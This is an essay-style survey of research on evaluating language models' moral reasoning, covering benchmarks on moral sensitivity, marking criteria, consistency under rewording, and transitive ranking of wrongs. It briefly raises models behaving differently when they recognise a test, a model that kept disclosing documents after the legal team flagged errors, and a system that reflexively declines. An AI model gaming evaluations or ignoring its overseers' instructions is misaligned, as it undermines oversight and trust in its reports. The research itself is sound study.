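If the system gave all five verdicts and, when the tester asked why, gave reasons that changed with the facts, that would be evidence of competence. The last version has the same verdict as the original, but the main reason is now her safety.

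Several patterns would count against competence. A system that always declines is following a rule without seeing what the rule is for. A system that tells the husband whenever he asks politely is responding to the wrong feature, as is one whose answer depends on the day of the week. Guessing by coin toss would get all five verdicts right one time in 32, so a single item proves little, but the chance of getting three such items right is only about one in 33,000.

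Harding and Sharadin use the same method to test whether a model is trying to add. If every item is about confidentiality, a model could pass by recognising patterns from thousands of similar cases. If it also passed on unfamiliar subjects, a critic who still credited pattern recognition would have to explain how recognising those patterns differed from recognising what matters morally.

### Spotting what matters

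*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, finds that most existing tests mainly check whether models' verdicts match people's. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov and colleagues, instead scored five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and noticing what further information would help.

In the first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public answered questions about 12 published cases. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each ability. The researchers turned these choices into a score, β, with the public's answers at zero. If a model has a β of 0.33, its answer has a 58% chance of being chosen over the public's, since 1/(1 + e^−0.33) ≈ 0.58.

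No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five abilities. Four did better at identifying relevant features, and four at noticing missing information. But published cases make much of this easier, because their writers leave out irrelevant details, such as the weather, and use words like "steal" that show what is at stake.

For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 unpublished stories, removed the morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. They also recruited professional philosophers. The table shows how often each model would beat the public's answer at identifying relevant features, based on the published scores:

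| Model | Published cases | New, cluttered cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |

Claude and Gemini also became worse than the public at weighing the features. No model differed clearly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a judgement, but Gemini was better than the public at noticing missing information. The philosophers did no better than the public on any measure.

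The change is real but modest, and its cause is uncertain. Besides being cluttered, the new cases were ones that no model could have trained on, and a different group of the public answered them. For each case, the researchers picked the best of several answers from the public and from the philosophers, so the human answers were better than average, but they used each model's first answer. All six models are now old, and GPT-4o helped rewrite the stories, which may have made them easier for it.

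The result on missing information is encouraging for roles such as the clinician's, but less so than it seems, because the researchers asked every model what else it would want to know. A clinician has to notice without being asked that the thyroid patient's blood test is out of date.

### Marking the analysis

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested moral reasoning on a larger scale, with 1,000 dilemmas. People with philosophical training wrote marking criteria for each dilemma. A criterion might be that the answer considers everyone affected. Some criteria carry more weight than others, and some penalise harmful advice. Another language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Strong models typically scored between 60% and 75%, which looked disappointing.

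Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar, who also worked on Kilov's study, reply in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the test underrated the models, because an essay on a dilemma doesn't have to mention every consideration its writer knows. So they gave three leading models the same task as the philosophers, which was to write the criteria, for 100 of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6's criteria captured 89% of the human ones, although its essays had scored 71%. The lowest of the three, Gemini 2.5 Pro, captured 84%.

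They also found that 44% of the human criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should fit most good answers rather than one line of argument. When they had models rewrite these criteria to be more general, the average score for 13 models rose from 71% to 89%.

This is a good reason to distrust the original scores, but the new ones have problems too. The capture rate doesn't penalise a model for listing too much, so a model can raise its score by listing more considerations. Much smaller models did almost as well, and one of them, LLaMA 3.1 8B, captured 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either identifying moral considerations is easy or this way of measuring it is too lenient to separate strong models from weak ones. Zhu and Lazar also acknowledge that they have no human score for comparison. A score of 89% would be better than a second philosopher's if that philosopher's criteria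 captured only 70% of the first's, but worse if they captured 98%.

The two studies that Lazar worked on are compatible. A model may know nearly everything that could matter in a dilemma and still miss what does matter when the story includes irrelevant details. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that researchers test which values models hold but neglect whether models can work out what those values require in practice. For example, a model that ranks privacy highly still has to know what privacy requires when paramedics ask about someone's unconscious wife.

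Another difficulty is that a model used to mark the answers may have the same moral blind spots as the model being tested. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls this a bootstrapping problem and proposes checking whether a model picks out the same moral features when someone changes details that shouldn't matter. This check doesn't require anyone to mark the answers as right or wrong.

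### Whether the verdicts are consistent

Models often fail checks of this kind. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, a technical-support agent has to recommend upgrades to customers whose plans don't suit them, and a confused elderly customer has already turned one down because of the cost. The other two jobs involve a chemical leak and a question about a financial company's data policies. In the standard versions, both of the available choices are defensible. The researchers wrote five wordings of each case and five levels of seriousness, such as upgrades costing from a trivial fee to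 half the customer's monthly pension. They ran each model 10,500 times and scored it on four properties:

- **Stability.** Rewording the case shouldn't change how often the model recommends the upgrade.
- **Monotonicity.** As the price rises, the rate of recommendation may rise, fall or stay the same, but it shouldn't go back and forth. The score is roughly the net change divided by the total movement. If the rates are 90%, 60%, 70%, 30% and 10%, the total movement is 100 points and the net change is 80, so the score is 0.8.
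- **Decisiveness.** At each price, the score is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the rate of recommendation. A model that recommends the upgrade half the time scores 0, and one that does so 90% of the time scores 0.64.
- **Pareto viability.** In extra versions of the case, everyone affected prefers the same option and the people in charge permit it. The score is twice the share of correct choices minus one, so guessing scores 0.

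The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four component scores. A model that always recommended the upgrade would be perfectly stable and decisive, but it would be right in only half of the clear cases, so its overall score would be zero.

No model did well in all three jobs. The averages ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Doing well in one job didn't predict doing well in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policies. Rewording alone changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate by 99 percentage points in one job at a single level of seriousness.

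The models still responded to what was at stake. Claude recommended the cheapest upgrade 96% of the time and the most expensive 2% of the time, and only five of the 27 monotonicity scores were below 0.9. Libert and colleagues suggest that such systems can't yet be aligned with human values in any meaningful sense, but three scripted cases with two options each are limited evidence for so broad a claim. A slight push can decide between two nearly equal options, so a large swing is less alarming there than when one option is plainly wrong. Even so, two pensioners in the same position shouldn't get opposite advice because their cases were phrased differently. In a separate test about insider trading, three of seven models refused to break the law at every setting of randomness.

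The overall score can also make a model look more competent than it is. Claude scored 0.81 on the data policies but only 0.43 on clear cases, which means it chose wrongly in more than a quarter of them. It kept disclosing details even after the legal team had said the internal documents contained errors.

### Whether models can rank wrongs

Judgements must also be consistent across different choices. Suppose a model judges lying to a patient worse than breaking a promise, breaking a promise worse than disobeying a supervisor, and disobeying a supervisor worse than lying to a patient. It can't be ranking these wrongs by how bad they are, because the three judgements are not transitive and no ranking fits them all.

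*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with short descriptions of wrongs, each violating one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty. For each of the 21 pairs of principles, a model had to choose the worse wrong. The researchers presented the pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, which produced 60 sets of choices across the five models. The model's more likely choices fitted a single ranking in 36 sets, but it followed a ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight.

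Haas and her co-authors think a system with many different users should be able to accommodate several moral outlooks. Wasson and colleagues therefore also checked whether a model might be drawing on a mixture of rankings, but only 13 sets fitted that description.

If a model decided each of the 21 pairs by tossing a coin, the chance that its choices would fit some ranking is 7!/2²¹, or about one in 400. A result of sixty per cent therefore means the models were far from choosing at random. Some of the order may come from the materials, since the physical harms were always more severe than the disloyal acts.

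Presentation order had a more worrying effect. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking or changed how the choices failed to form one. When each model's choices were averaged over severity and order, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. Wasson and colleagues call this an illusion created by averaging. A patient gets one answer to one version of a question, so the average is little comfort to her. This is true even if, as a defender could argue, averaging removes a known bias and reveals the model's underlying view, much as a doctor averages several blood pressure readings.

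The researchers had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning to read their choices directly. Models that think before they answer might do better.

### Whether people would pass

People would probably pass some of these tests and fail others. Wasson and colleagues cite research finding that people's moral judgements are transitive, but also evidence that they change with the order and wording of cases. They say it is still unsettled whether such effects are larger in models. The philosophers in Kilov's study were no better than the public at spotting what mattered, so expertise may not help much.

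Libert and colleagues tested no people, and it would be difficult to give people the same test, because a nurse who had to decide about the same pensioner a hundred times would remember her earlier answers. Researchers could instead give each of five wordings to a different group of a hundred nurses. If the nurses were evenly split and wording had no effect, the highest and lowest groups would still typically differ by about 12 points by chance. If the groups differed by 15 points while the models' rates differed by 60, models would clearly be more sensitive to wording than nurses. If the nurses also differed by 60, the result would count against models no more than against nurses.

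Such a study would also show how much nurses disagree with one another. Patients already get different treatment depending on which nurse is on duty. A model that gave the same answer 80% of the time might be more consistent than a ward of nurses who disagreed with one another, even if each nurse always gave the same answer.

### What a pass would establish

Libert and colleagues give two possible explanations for the swings. A model may have a settled view that wording obscures, or it may have no view apart from its response to each wording. Researchers could help decide between these by training a model to ignore rewording in some jobs and then testing it in others. If it also became steadier in the new jobs, that would suggest it already had a settled view.

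The tests can also detect differences that matter in a role. Suppose Anna only follows the hospital's rule on honesty, while Beth knows what the rule is for. Five versions of a case could distinguish them if the rule didn't cover some of the versions. These tests therefore bear directly on whether a system responds to moral reasons, as long as it doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

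The tests in this section provide much less evidence about concern. Freire and colleagues write that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Ruth would pass every test even though she feels nothing for her patients. Tom is moved by all of them but might overlook the frightened wife's record.

Answerability is even harder to measure with these tests, because it depends partly on arrangements outside the system. A tester could check whether the system admits a mistake to the husband and explains it honestly, but she would have to read the clinic's contract with the developer to find out who would compensate his wife.
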